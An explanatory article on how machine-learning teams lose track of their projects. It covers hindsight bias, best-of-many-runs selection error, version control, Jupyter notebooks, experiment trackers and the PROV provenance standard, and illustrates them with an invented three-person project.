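# Losing track of a machine-learning project: thin records, reconstructing progress, and logging decisions

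## What does it mean to lose track of a machine-learning project?

Losing track of a machine-learning project means being unable to say afterwards when an important result first appeared, which change produced it, or why the team made the choices it did. This can happen even when the final result is sound and the files are intact. A team may have a working model, the code that trained it and thousands of lines of log output, and still have no good explanation of what made the model work.

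Machine-learning projects are hard to keep track of partly because they advance by trial and error. A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts step by step until the model does better on example data. Researchers can't easily predict which settings will work, so they try one combination, look at the result, change something and try again.

A run is one execution of a training or evaluation program with fixed settings, and its configuration is the full set of those settings. The configuration includes the hyperparameters, which are choices researchers fix before training starts, such as how large a step the program takes each time it adjusts the weights. It also includes the version of the data and the random seed, a number from which the program derives its apparently random choices, such as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their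 seeds can produce somewhat different models.

During training, the program periodically saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. A team can use a checkpoint to resume training or to test the model as it was at that point. Checkpoints take up a lot of disk space, so teams often delete most of them. Programmers track changes to the code separately, in a version-control system such as Git, which stores each saved change as a dated commit with a short message from the programmer.

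Progress is measured by a score, which a program called the scorer produces by marking the model's answers. Changing the scorer can therefore change the score even if the model stays the same. The provenance of a result is the record of the data, code, settings and choices that produced it.

### An invented project

An invented project illustrates these terms. Three researchers, Ruth, Tomasz and Irene, spend 42 days training a model to solve short mathematics problems. They make 240 runs, or nearly six a day. The recorded score on their 500-problem test rises from 41% (205 problems right) at the start to 58% (290 right) at the end. Sixteen checkpoints survive, one for every fifteen runs.

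Three people work on the project at once, so the 240 runs form several overlapping lines of work. A run that Ruth starts on a Tuesday may build on her own run from the week before and have no connection to the one Tomasz finished on Monday. Sorting the runs by date shows their order but not which earlier run each one built on. Several settings may also change between a run and the one it builds on, so even a clear jump in the score can have more than one possible cause.

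When the work is over, a colleague asks when the improvement came and what caused it. Ruth says it came in the second week, because she had cleaned the training data. Tomasz remembers it coming in the fourth week, when he changed how the size of the training steps shrinks over time. Irene thinks a good part of the gain came in the fifth week, when she changed the scorer to accept answers in more formats, and that the model may have improved by less than 17 points. If Ruth is right, the team should probably clean more data, but if Irene is right, it should start by rescoring the old answers.

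### What a record can hold

A project's records can show what the team ran, what came out, and why the team chose the next step. For one of Tomasz's runs from the fourth week, he ran a particular commit with a particular configuration, starting at a particular time. The run produced a score, some measurements made during training and perhaps a checkpoint. He chose this run because he had seen training become unstable near the end and suspected the step size. He also thought about changing the data, but changing the step size was quicker to try.

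An experiment tracker can capture the execution and outcome of each run without any effort from Tomasz on the day, by storing the settings, code version and measurements. His reasons usually reach the record only if he writes them down, though a chat thread or an email may preserve some of them by accident.

People who teach record-keeping have noticed that settings are of little use without the reasons for them. The University of Colorado's *The Laboratory Notebook*, a guide for physics students updated in June 2026, distinguishes objective information (parameters, settings and data) from the researcher's impressions, analysis and plans. It warns that students who list only values and data will probably be unable to make sense of their notes later. For computational work, *Computing Workflows for Biologists* also recommends that researchers note why they take each step when exploring different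 parameters, and why they choose the final option. *Ten simple rules for getting started with command-line bioinformatics* describes researchers who, when it is time to publish, look back at their results and wonder which parameters they settled on and why they used a particular tool. An experiment tracker would record the parameters but not the reason for using the tool.

In *The Lab Journal*, lispmeister (2026), a pseudonymous developer, describes building Cambrian, a system in which a language model generates successive versions of a program. On 3 April 2026, ten versions in a row failed with the same error. The commit that fixed the problem has a one-line message naming the correction. The much longer journal entry for that day records a diagnosis that wrongly blamed the language model, a proposed workaround that was also wrong, and the actual cause, which was an incorrect command in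 the surrounding code. It also includes a follow-up analysis that attributed 82% of the failures first blamed on the model in that period to faults in the infrastructure around it. Besides the fix, a reader of the journal would learn that the team had a habit of blaming the wrong component, which is more useful to know the next time something breaks. This is the developer's own account, published to promote a journal template, so it is better evidence of what a journal can contain than of how much keeping one helps.

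### Two ways of losing track

Sometimes nobody made a record. If Tomasz never wrote down why he changed the step size, searching the team's files won't recover his reason. In other cases the record exists, but nobody has read or summarised it. The log files could hold complete and correct settings and scores for all 240 runs, and still none of the three researchers could say what the runs showed.

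Unread records and unrecorded reasons feel much alike to a team, since in both cases a question comes up and nobody can answer it, but they need different remedies. The team can read old records at any later date, as long as the files survive. At five minutes a run, reading the configurations and scores of 240 runs takes 20 hours, which is tedious but possible. If nobody wrote down a reason, the team can at best reconstruct it, which means working out the history afterwards from whatever evidence survives, and the conclusion may be wrong.

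Storing more records is therefore unlikely to help a team that does not read the ones it has. It may make matters worse, because there is more to read. A summary of the logs will not contain Tomasz's reasons if nobody logged them.

A single log can have both problems at once. Cambrian had accumulated about 200 commits in eleven days, with messages such as "fix streaming bug", and lispmeister calls that log useless for understanding the state of the project. The list of changes was complete, but the messages were too thin to explain them, and the list didn't show where the project stood. That information came from the project's journal, which had 46 dated entries and included a summary of 21 earlier sessions. Scientists in other fields describe similar problems when records are poor. Caroline Lynn Kamerlin, a structural biologist at Uppsala University, told Elizabeth Pain, who interviewed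 researchers about their notebooks for Science Careers, that returning to old data without strong documentation can be a bit like an archaeological expedition. Matteo Falessi, a theoretical plasma physicist who runs no laboratory experiments, said in the same set of interviews that without good notes he would probably do the same calculations many times.

### What a laboratory notebook is for

Experimental scientists faced this problem long before computers, and for several hundred years they have dealt with it by keeping laboratory notebooks. A lab notebook is a dated running account, written by the people doing the work, of what they did, saw and thought. Some notebooks have become historical sources. *Writing the Laboratory Notebook*, by Beavon, quotes Peter Day on those of the physicist Michael Faraday, which historians value for their detail about experiments and for showing directly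 how his thinking developed.

Official guidance also treats a scientist's thinking as work to be recorded. *Guidelines for Scientific Record Keeping in the Intramural Research Program* (2008), written for scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines a notebook as "a record of both physical and mental activity". Entries should cover who did the work, what they did, when, how and why they did it, which materials they used, what they found, how they interpret it and what the next step is. NIH's *Guidelines on the Conduct of Research* (2026) still covers record-keeping, including electronic records.

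The US government's Idaho National Laboratory distinguishes notebooks from logbooks and journals in *Proper Use and Maintenance of Laboratory Notebooks* (2012), a template for universities. A logbook is a chronological record of routine operations. It belongs to no particular person, and nobody uses it to interpret data. A journal is a personal record of experiences and reflections. A researcher uses a notebook both to record data and to interpret them. By these definitions, the automatic output of a training run is a logbook, however detailed it is.

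The best-known manual on laboratory notebooks is *Writing the Laboratory Notebook* (American Chemical Society, 1985) by Howard Kanare, who managed chemical services at a laboratory in Illinois. In *Electronic Lab Notes*, Kanare writes that a notebook is among a scientist's most valuable tools if it is up to date and safe from damage and loss, and if its entries are complete, detailed and authenticated by witnesses.

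*Excellence in Laboratory Notekeeping* (Ashcraft and Prabhakar, 2012), a set of teaching notes drawn from his book, gives the working rules behind that sentence. The researcher first writes down the problem and an experimental plan, which preserves the original intent. The researcher then records observations as they happen and leaves interpretation for a later section, where speculation is welcome. The record should have enough detail for another researcher to repeat the work and make the same observations. It can also include failed experiments, because they may suggest what to try next.

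An entry made in this way is a contemporaneous record, meaning that somebody wrote it when the event happened. Much of the notebook's value depends on that, and some fussy-looking rules protect it. Idaho National Laboratory tells researchers to correct a mistake with a single line through it, initialled and dated, and never to obscure or backdate an entry. Researchers make later additions as new entries, with the current date and a reference to the old entry. A later reader can then see what the writer believed on a given day, including what turned out to be false. If Irene had kept such a notebook, it would show the day she changed the scorer and what she expected the change to do.

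Other rules for notebooks have little to do with understanding the work. In *Misconduct Case Stresses Importance Of Good Notekeeping*, Kanare told Rayl that students need notes for their dissertations, that industrial scientists need them for patents, and that good notebooks also make researchers more productive. NIH adds that notebooks help scientists refute false allegations of misconduct, and it sets stricter standards for notebooks that must support a patent claim, including permanent ink and a witness who understands the work but is not a co-inventor. A machine-learning team with no patent in view could do without permanent ink, but it would still need to record dates and reasons.

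Keeping a notebook takes time. According to the University of Colorado guide, most researchers feel that they should be writing more, and very few feel that they spend too long on it. A lighter alternative is the decision record, a short dated note that records a decision, the options, the reasons and the expected result.

### Why version control seemed to be enough

Programmers mostly did without notebooks. In *Software Engineers should keep lab notebooks*, the programmer nelhage recalls that an introductory software-engineering course at MIT tried for a few semesters to make students keep one. The students complained and ridiculed the idea, although nelhage suspects that the course also handled it badly. Programmers felt that further notes were superfluous because version control already documents how code develops. There also seemed to be little point in carefully recording the result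 of a test that anyone could run again, since computers are mostly deterministic and computing time is cheap.

The same attitude appears in computational science. Schnell (2015) writes in *Ten Simple Rules for a Computational Biologist's Laboratory Notebook* that persuading his own team to keep notebooks is one of the major hurdles of running a computational biology laboratory, and that the members who only do modelling are the hardest to convince. A data scientist at a medical company, puzzled by the notebooks that the biologists there kept, wrote to KV, an advice columnist for the computing society ACM. The data scientist could not remember having to record an experiment in any computer science course.

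The argument is fairly good for an ordinary program, because the same input gives the same output, often within seconds. It is weaker for training a model. One run can occupy expensive hardware for days, and repeating it requires the same data, settings and seed as well as the same code. A commit of the code alone does not guarantee all of these, and even a perfect repeat would show only what happened the first time.

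Finished code shows what the designer chose, as nelhage points out, but the rejected options are lost unless somebody writes them down. If requirements change, one of those options may become the better choice. nelhage also sets a standard for people who speed up programs, which is closer to machine learning. They should end a session with documented evidence of how much faster the program became, where the speed-up came from, and everything they tried and how much each attempt helped. Ruth, Tomasz and Irene lack this kind of evidence about scores. Schnell's ten rules include using version control, but also writing down every experiment, meeting and idea, with a note on why each entry matters, and keeping a table of contents so that others can find things.

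Defenders of version control can still reply that the people who did the work will remember their reasons. Even lispmeister, who wants a journal for work done with AI, grants that people working on familiar code without AI can usually reconstruct the context from memory. In *Using an engineering notebook*, ntietz, a programmer who has kept one since 2016, assumes the opposite. Reasoning that "Future you is someone else", ntietz writes notes as if for a stranger.

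## Can researchers rely on memory and their sense of progress?

Thin records do harm mainly because researchers can't rely on memory to fill in what they expected, tried and found. Psychologists have studied memory for expectations since the 1970s and have found that once people know how something turned out, they tend to believe they saw it coming, an error known as hindsight bias.

### Remembering what one expected

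In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people judged how likely various outcomes of an event had been. Those who knew which outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who didn't. When asked to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, they still gave answers more like those of people who knew it.

These people had made no earlier prediction to misremember. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested memory directly. In 1972 they gave students in Israel a list of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's coming visit to China, such as a meeting with Mao, and asked how probable each was. They did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union, without mentioning any memory test. Between two weeks and several months later, they asked the students to write down the same probabilities again or, if they couldn't remember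 them, the ones they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had (67% after two weeks and 84% after three months or more). Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers, which implies that students would remember an original estimate of 40% as about 69%. The bias was much weaker for events that students believed had not happened, where only 57% erred in the expected direction, toward lower probabilities.

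The study was small, and only 53% of the students who made predictions were in class for the second session. The 84% counts one class twice because its students answered about both trips. The difference between short and long delays was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the study is better evidence that the bias exists than that it grows with time.

Later work also found this bias but suggests that it is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17. They also found that general-knowledge questions, which are common in laboratory studies, can produce unusually large effects. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results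 nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.39, if we randomly chose one person who knows the outcome and one who doesn't, the first would give it a higher probability about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but the atlas records two lower-profile attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. All three tested judgements people made when they knew the outcome, so they are less direct evidence about how people remember their own predictions.

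Changing one's mind after learning an outcome can be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls from an urn that holds an unknown mix of red and blue. Drawing a blue ball is evidence that the urn contains more blue than one had thought, but not evidence of what one had guessed before the draw. Yet when people try to recall their old beliefs, they seem to start from their current ones and adjust too little.

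Learning may even cause some of the distortion. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß and colleagues, 2023) reports that when people learned facts about other objects in the same domain, their memory of their earlier estimates shifted and their estimates of new objects improved. If this carries over to research, a researcher who has learned a lot about step sizes in the past month may, because of that learning, misremember what they believed about them before.

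People can misremember their actions in a similar way. In *Keeping a "dry lab" lab notebook*, Okamoto describes keeping detailed notes on her computational work in biology. She convinces herself that she did, or at least meant to do, what she now knows to be right, and is then confused when the program doesn't work. She checks her notebook to see what she actually did. This is one person's account, but the mistake is easy to make in machine learning, where the wrong setting and the right one may differ by a single digit.

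### Feeling faster and being faster

A sense of progress depends on more than memory. To judge whether a change helped, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which they can't observe. A 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how badly experienced people can misjudge such a comparison.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had reduced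 their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when they could use AI.

The measured times also came from the developers, who logged how long they spent on each task. Many also recorded their screens. Their logs and their overall impressions at the end conflicted even on whether AI had helped or hurt. The study could use the logs to measure AI's effect because it chose at random which tasks allowed AI. A researcher who changes a model's settings and feels that work is going better has neither a log nor random assignment.

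The trial does not establish why the developers were wrong. They may have found working with AI easier and mistaken that ease for speed. Some developers reported that it took less effort, but Becker and colleagues class the evidence on this as unclear. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share reviewing AI output, writing prompts and waiting.

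METR's confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been very small. However, even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving that developers believed AI had given them. The evidence that they misjudged the effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down much.

METR's later results make the slowdown a poor guide to current tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the original study, METR estimated that AI reduced time on tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

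METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the real speed-up is probably larger. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks in the no-AI group. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. This problem affects the logs, which in 2025 had been the more reliable of the two accounts.

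The follow-up reports no new comparison between the speed-up developers felt and the one METR measured. The 2025 finding about perception still stands, but it comes from a study of 16 developers working on code they knew very well.

People have meanwhile begun to report larger speedups. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier findings in mind. If so, people who know about the gap answer differently, and it is hard to tell from the answers alone whose are more accurate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes using staff surveys as only one of several measures of how much AI contributes to AI research, alongside randomised trials and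 records of how researchers spend their time.

### Forgetting which choices came first

Hindsight bias also blurs people's memory of the order of events. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr described a practice he called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), in which a researcher sees a result, thinks of an explanation, and presents that explanation as an earlier prediction. Some researchers may do this knowingly, but a researcher who misremembers what they expected can do it in good faith.

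It matters whether a prediction was made before the result was seen, because an explanation fitted to a result afterward is not tested by it. Suppose a team makes a change that has no effect, then compares old and new scores on twenty types of problem, using a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team might find a gain in geometry, think of a good reason for it, and a month later remember having expected it. Anyone who trusts that memory will put the chance of a false alarm at 5%, as if the team had set out to test only geometry.

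A team can have a related problem even if it does only one analysis. The statistician Andrew Gelman and his co-author Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. Suppose a team looks through a model's answers, notices that the scorer is rejecting correct ones because of their format, and decides to accept them. The team has made one decision and calculated one score, so it has no discarded attempts to forget. But it would not have looked if the score had already been high, and it would have made a different decision if the answers had looked different. A calculation that treats the scoring rule as fixed in advance will therefore underestimate how easily luck could have produced a good score.

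Accepting those answers may well be the right decision. But to interpret the score, a reader needs to know whether the team chose the rule before or after seeing the answers, and people remember that kind of detail badly.

### The cost of forgotten attempts

Forgetting unsuccessful runs has a cost that one can calculate. Suppose that a team makes forty runs, and that each produces a model with a true accuracy of 50%. None is better than any other. The team tests each model on 500 problems. By luck, some models will get more than 250 right and others fewer. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

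√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points.

A single run's score is not biased in either direction, but the best of several runs tends to score too high because the team selects it for its high score. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the best of forty runs is on average about 2.16 standard errors above the true value. The team's best run would therefore score about 54.8% on average, 4.8 points too high.

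The forty runs would also feel like progress at the time. Even with no real improvement, the team should expect about three new best scores after its first run. If it remembers those and forgets the rest, it will remember the project as improving steadily.

A model with 50% accuracy has about a 1.4% chance of getting at least 275 of 500 problems right. If a team tests forty such models, the chance that at least one does this well is about 44%. A team that remembers only one run will use the 1.4% figure and conclude that it has found a real improvement.

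The expected error rises with the number of runs, quickly at first and then more slowly. It is about 2.6 points for the best of five runs, 3.4 for ten, 4.8 for forty and 5.6 for a hundred. A rough count is therefore much better than none. Confusing forty runs with fifty makes little difference, though confusing one with ten matters a good deal.

These figures assume independent errors, but runs tested on the same 500 problems usually share some of their error. If the test happens to contain many easy problems, all forty scores go up together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the best run would score about 3.4 points above the average instead of 4.8. This kind of chance variation can't by itself explain the invented project's 17-point rise, even over 240 runs, but it could easily explain smaller steps of three or four points along the way.

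Testing the winner on new problems removes the error, because the luck that made it the winner does not carry over. Researchers often do this by choosing a model on one set of problems, called validation data, and reporting its score on another, called test data. A reader still can't tell from the test score how much searching the team needed to find the model.

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) addressed that omission. Trying more settings produces more lucky scores, but it also finds settings that really are better, so a method can look superior because its developers tried more of them. The paper compared a simple statistical model with a neural network at judging the sentiment of film reviews. The statistical model had the higher expected score when each had fewer than ten attempts, but the neural network overtook it with more. Readers could not see this in a paper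 that reported only each model's best score.

They proposed that researchers report the expected best score for every number of attempts, n, up to the number they made. The calculation starts from the chance that one run scores no higher than some value v. The chance that all n runs score no higher than v is that probability multiplied by itself n times. Subtracting the chance that all of them score below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v:

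expected best of n = sum over all v of v × [P(score ≤ v)ⁿ − P(score < v)ⁿ].

The researchers estimate these probabilities from the scores they already have, without any further runs, provided they kept the bad scores as well as the good ones.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate tends to be too low, because the formula includes cases in which the same run appears twice. For five runs with scores of 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, the formula gives 50.8 as the expected best of two. Averaging over the ten pairs of different runs, as the paper recommends, gives 51.0. The difference is small here, but in one of the paper's simulations the original formula ranked two models in the wrong order.

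Both versions assume that a team picks its settings at random. The calculation fits less well when people adjust settings by hand and each run builds on the last, as in the invented project. Dodge and colleagues call manual search the least reproducible kind, because different people would make different choices.

Published papers rarely contained what either calculation needs. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported how many settings the researchers had tried. They also estimated that matching one well-known model's published score by random search would take about 55 attempts and 18 days on a single graphics processor. The original paper had not reported how its developers chose the settings, so readers could not find out how many attempts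 they had made, though some of the developers may have known exactly.

### When a project only seems to have stalled

Feeling lost also does not show that a project has stalled, because a team may feel that way even when it has improved its model a great deal.

People's judgements about their work do contain information. In METR's 2025 trial, developers were wrong about the effect of AI, but their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks that allowed AI and 0.59 for the others. Developers' views on the effect of AI may also be informative. TFD (2026) reanalysed the follow-up data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. A team's feeling that something has gone wrong is likewise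 a reason to look into it.

Hindsight bias may hide progress. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication, with 608 participants, of a 1977 study of how people judge experimental results. Knowing a result made it seem more predictable. Similarly, Fischhoff and Beyth's students remembered being less surprised by events than their original predictions implied. If researchers react to their own results in the same way, much of what they learn in a month will soon seem obvious, and they may conclude that they have learned very little.

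Noisy scores can hide progress as well. Suppose a model really improves from 50% to 53%, and the team tests the old and new versions on 500 problems each. If the errors are independent, the new version will score no higher than the old one about one time in six. The team would see a flat or falling score and might abandon a change that had worked. With 5,000 problems each, the new version would fail to outscore the old one only about once in 700 comparisons.

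## Where do the records of a machine-learning project break down?

Researchers who can't rely on memory have to go back to the project's records. The code is usually in version control, the exploratory work in notebooks, the settings and scores in an experiment tracker, the checkpoints and data on disk, and the discussion in a chat service. Each of these holds part of the project's history, which can be lost in different ways depending on where it is kept.

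Machine-learning projects often produce a lot to keep track of. For *Machine learning experiment management tools* (2024), Idowu, Osman and colleagues surveyed 81 practitioners, 75 of whom had run machine-learning experiments. More than half of the 75 had at some point made 50 or more runs. About four in five made at least some runs by hand, studying each result before deciding what to change next. People who used experiment management tools used 2.7 on average, so even one person's history may be spread across several places.

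### Version control

Version control records the date of each commit, but not when anyone ran the code or which data they used. It contains only what programmers choose to commit.

Suppose Tomasz commits his code at 9 a.m., edits the training program at 2 p.m., starts a run five minutes later and commits the edit at 5 p.m. A tracker that records the latest commit when a run starts will record the 9 a.m. version. Anyone who retrieves that version later will get code that did not produce the run's score, and may see no sign of the mismatch. If the run instead goes badly and he undoes the edit without committing it, the code that ran is lost.

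Shared computing clusters make this worse. Arbel and Zouaoui (2024), in *MLXP*, point out that when a cluster is busy, a job may wait in a queue while researchers make several more changes to the code, some of them faulty, and then run on code that nobody meant to test. They designed their tool, MLXP, to avoid this problem by managing code versions automatically.

Programmers can also lose history by tidying it. Suppose Ruth writes her data-cleaning program in ten commits over a week, then squashes them (combines them into one) before adding her work to the team's shared code. The final program is the same, but the shared history lacks the nine intermediate versions and usually their dates. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents and its ancestors, so a rewritten commit gets a new identifier. If the tracker stored the identifier of Ruth's fourth commit, it now matches no commit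 in the shared history. The original may survive for a while on Ruth's computer, but Git eventually deletes commits that no branch or other label leads to.

Teams have a good reason to squash commits, since one clear commit is easier to read than ten that say "fix". They can squash and still keep the code behind each run they care about by putting a permanent label on the commit that produced it.

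Version control was designed for text files such as code, and it handles large datasets and models badly. *Asset Management in Machine Learning* (Idowu, Strüber and Berger, 2021) cites earlier interviews in which every practitioner kept versions of the code only, and many tracked the rest of their experiments in emails, spreadsheets and notes. Better tools have since become common, but not everyone uses them. In the 2024 survey, 44% of those without a specialised tool relied on Git to manage versions, 35% relied on naming conventions for files and folders, and 9% did not manage versions at all. People without specialised tools also reported overwriting important files without noticing.

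### Computational notebooks

A computational notebook is a document that mixes code, text and results. It is different from a lab notebook, though a careful author can use it as one. Jupyter, the most widely used system, divides a notebook into blocks called cells. Users can run the cells in any order and as often as they like, and the effects of each run stay in the program's memory.

As a result, the code in the notebook may not match what happened. Suppose one cell sets the step size to 0.001 and the next halves it. If Tomasz runs the second cell twice by mistake, the model trains with a step size of 0.00025, but a reader of the notebook would work out 0.0005. Jupyter numbers each execution, so a gap in the numbers shows that something else ran, but not what ran. If Tomasz edits a cell after running it, the edit leaves no gap in the numbers.

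*A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) measured how common these problems were. The researchers collected about 1.4 million public notebooks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and removed the duplicates. Among notebooks with a clear order of execution, 36% had cells that users had run out of order, and 77% had at least one gap in the cells' execution numbers.

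The researchers then tried to run 863,878 of the notebooks again, allowing five minutes for each. Only 24% finished without an error, and about one in six of those (4% of the total) gave the results stored in the file. The most common cause of failure was a missing software library, which stopped 29% of the notebooks. Another 15% failed because the code referred to something it had not defined, which can happen when an author deletes a cell after running it. A further 13% could not find or read a file.

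These figures probably overstate the problem for serious research. The collection includes coursework, and some differences in results may be harmless, such as those caused by random numbers. Pimentel and colleagues also ran the cells in their numbered order instead of from top to bottom, which they think may have lowered the rate of matching results. The notebooks date from 2018 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about current habits. But *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* cites another study with similar trouble, which reproduced only 3 of 22 notebooks from five published papers.

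Despite these faults, notebooks can preserve reasoning that other systems miss. Quaranta (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of Computational Notebooks for a Frictionless Transition*, describes a workshop with 18 data scientists at an Italian company. Some of them found a well-written notebook more useful than version control or other tracking tools for reconstructing an experiment's history and the thinking behind it.

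In Pimentel and colleagues' collection, 31% of notebooks had no text cells. Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks*, studied 297,800 notebooks and looked closely at about 150 statements. They found that notebook writers often made important design decisions by printing some output and looking at it. Only 8.5% of the notebooks contained an assertion, a line of code that states what should be true and stops the program if it isn't. A printed table may stay in the file until the cell is run again, but the file usually doesn't record what the writer concluded from the table.

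### Experiment trackers

Trackers can fix several of these problems because they store information while the program runs. Two of the best known are MLflow and Weights & Biases, which work in much the same way. For a single training run, the steps are roughly these:

1. The training program opens a run. The tracker gives the run an identifier and notes the start time, often along with the user's name and the latest commit.
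2. The program sends the settings as parameters, each with a name and a value, such as a step size of 0.0005.
3. During training, the program sends measurements, called metrics. Each has a name, a value, a time and usually a step number, so the tracker can draw a curve of how the measurement changed.
4. The program saves files, called artifacts. These may include checkpoints, charts and the model's answers to test problems.
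5. The program closes the run, and the tracker notes when it ended and whether it finished or failed.

Researchers can then sort all their runs by score or compare the settings of any two. Weights & Biases can also store the difference between the latest commit and the code on disk, which would have preserved Tomasz's 2 p.m. edit.

Trackers miss whatever the program does not send them. If Irene writes a rule directly into the scorer instead of making it a setting, the list of parameters will look the same before and after her change. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) recommends that programs automatically record the settings, commit, dataset versions, random seeds, software libraries and type of hardware for every run. Trackers also have a field for notes, but somebody has to fill it in.

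The best direct evidence that trackers help comes from an experiment by Idowu and colleagues with 15 software-engineering students. Each student trained models on three small datasets, using Neptune, a tracker with a web dashboard, for one; DVC, a command-line tool that extends Git to data and models, for another; and their own methods, such as spreadsheets and file names, for the third. Three groups of five students used the methods in different orders, and after each one they answered factual questions about the runs they had just made.

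Without a tool, students got 48% of their answers wrong, compared with 29% using DVC and 7% using Neptune. They attempted 84% of the questions without a tool, 96% with DVC and 98% with Neptune. The error rate with Neptune was significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between DVC and no tool was not statistically significant. So a tool may not help much if looking things up in it is awkward.

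The whole session took about six hours, so these students got nearly half of their answers wrong about work from the same day. Professionals might do better, and the sample was small, with only 15 students who were new to the tools. The results suggest that a good tracker helps people find out what they ran, but because the questions were purely factual, they can't show whether it also helps people recover their reasons.

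In the accompanying survey, 69% of practitioners used some experiment tool, but probably fewer kept a proper record. The tool they named second most often was Google Colab, a notebook service that the researchers note has no built-in way to track or compare runs.

There is little evidence on what practitioners actually log. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) examined the logging statements in machine-learning code. Developers logged hyperparameters such as step size, but only 15 statements (4.4%) recorded model weights, and many statements contained no measurement and served mainly for debugging. Its survey of practitioners received only 12 responses and asked whether their logs supported responsible AI principles, not whether the logs explained their choices. *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning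 Code* (2026) proposes a larger study that may help. It would look for logging flaws in 502 open-source projects and ask practitioners how common and harmful they find them.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Machine Learning Asset Management*, analysed 15,065 online posts about 25 tools for managing models, data and experiments. The most common topic was getting software environments and libraries to work (19% of posts), followed by deploying models (11%) and creating and training them (9%). These posts show what stops people from working on a given day. When nobody recorded why a colleague chose a particular step size, no error message appears and people online can't supply the reason, so a study of this kind is unlikely to detect missing records even if they are widespread.

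### What the PROV standard adds

A tracker's basic record is a list of runs, which does not show which run built on which. PROV, a standard for describing provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, can represent those connections. It uses three basic categories:

- An entity is a thing, such as a data file, a configuration, a checkpoint or a score.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a training run.
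- An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. This is broader than the sense of "agent" in AI.

The standard also defines links between them. Suppose Tomasz starts run B from a checkpoint that run A produced. In PROV, run B "used" that checkpoint, a data file and a configuration. The new checkpoint "wasGeneratedBy" run B and "wasDerivedFrom" the old checkpoint, and run B "wasAssociatedWith" Tomasz. A reader can follow the links backwards from any score to find every run, file and person that contributed to it. If the team finds a fault in a data file, it can follow the links forwards to find every result the fault may have affected.

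*yProv4ML* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes a recent implementation, a free software library modelled on MLflow so that users can switch easily. A program opens a run, logs parameters, metrics and artifacts, and closes the run, much as in the steps above. The library automatically adds some information, such as the software libraries the program needs. It then writes everything to a file in PROV-JSON, a text format for PROV records that other software can read, and can draw the links as a graph. Padovani and colleagues argue that existing trackers use proprietary formats and pay little attention to how results derive from one another. The second criticism is slightly overstated for Weights & Biases, which can link runs through the files they use and produce if the program declares those files.

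Samuel, Löffler and König-Ries (2020), in *Machine Learning Pipelines*, had already proposed extending an earlier PROV-based vocabulary to cover machine learning, and built a tool that compares successive executions of a Jupyter notebook. Researchers have used yProv4ML on jobs with more than 500 graphics processors, so it seems to handle large runs. However, the yProv4ML paper does not test whether people with PROV records answer questions about their projects any better.

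A PROV graph can show that run B started from run A's checkpoint, but not why Tomasz chose that checkpoint over another. Users can add a reason, or other information of their own, to any part of the graph, but the standard does not require them to give a reason. The graph can also be wrong if the files it refers to have changed.

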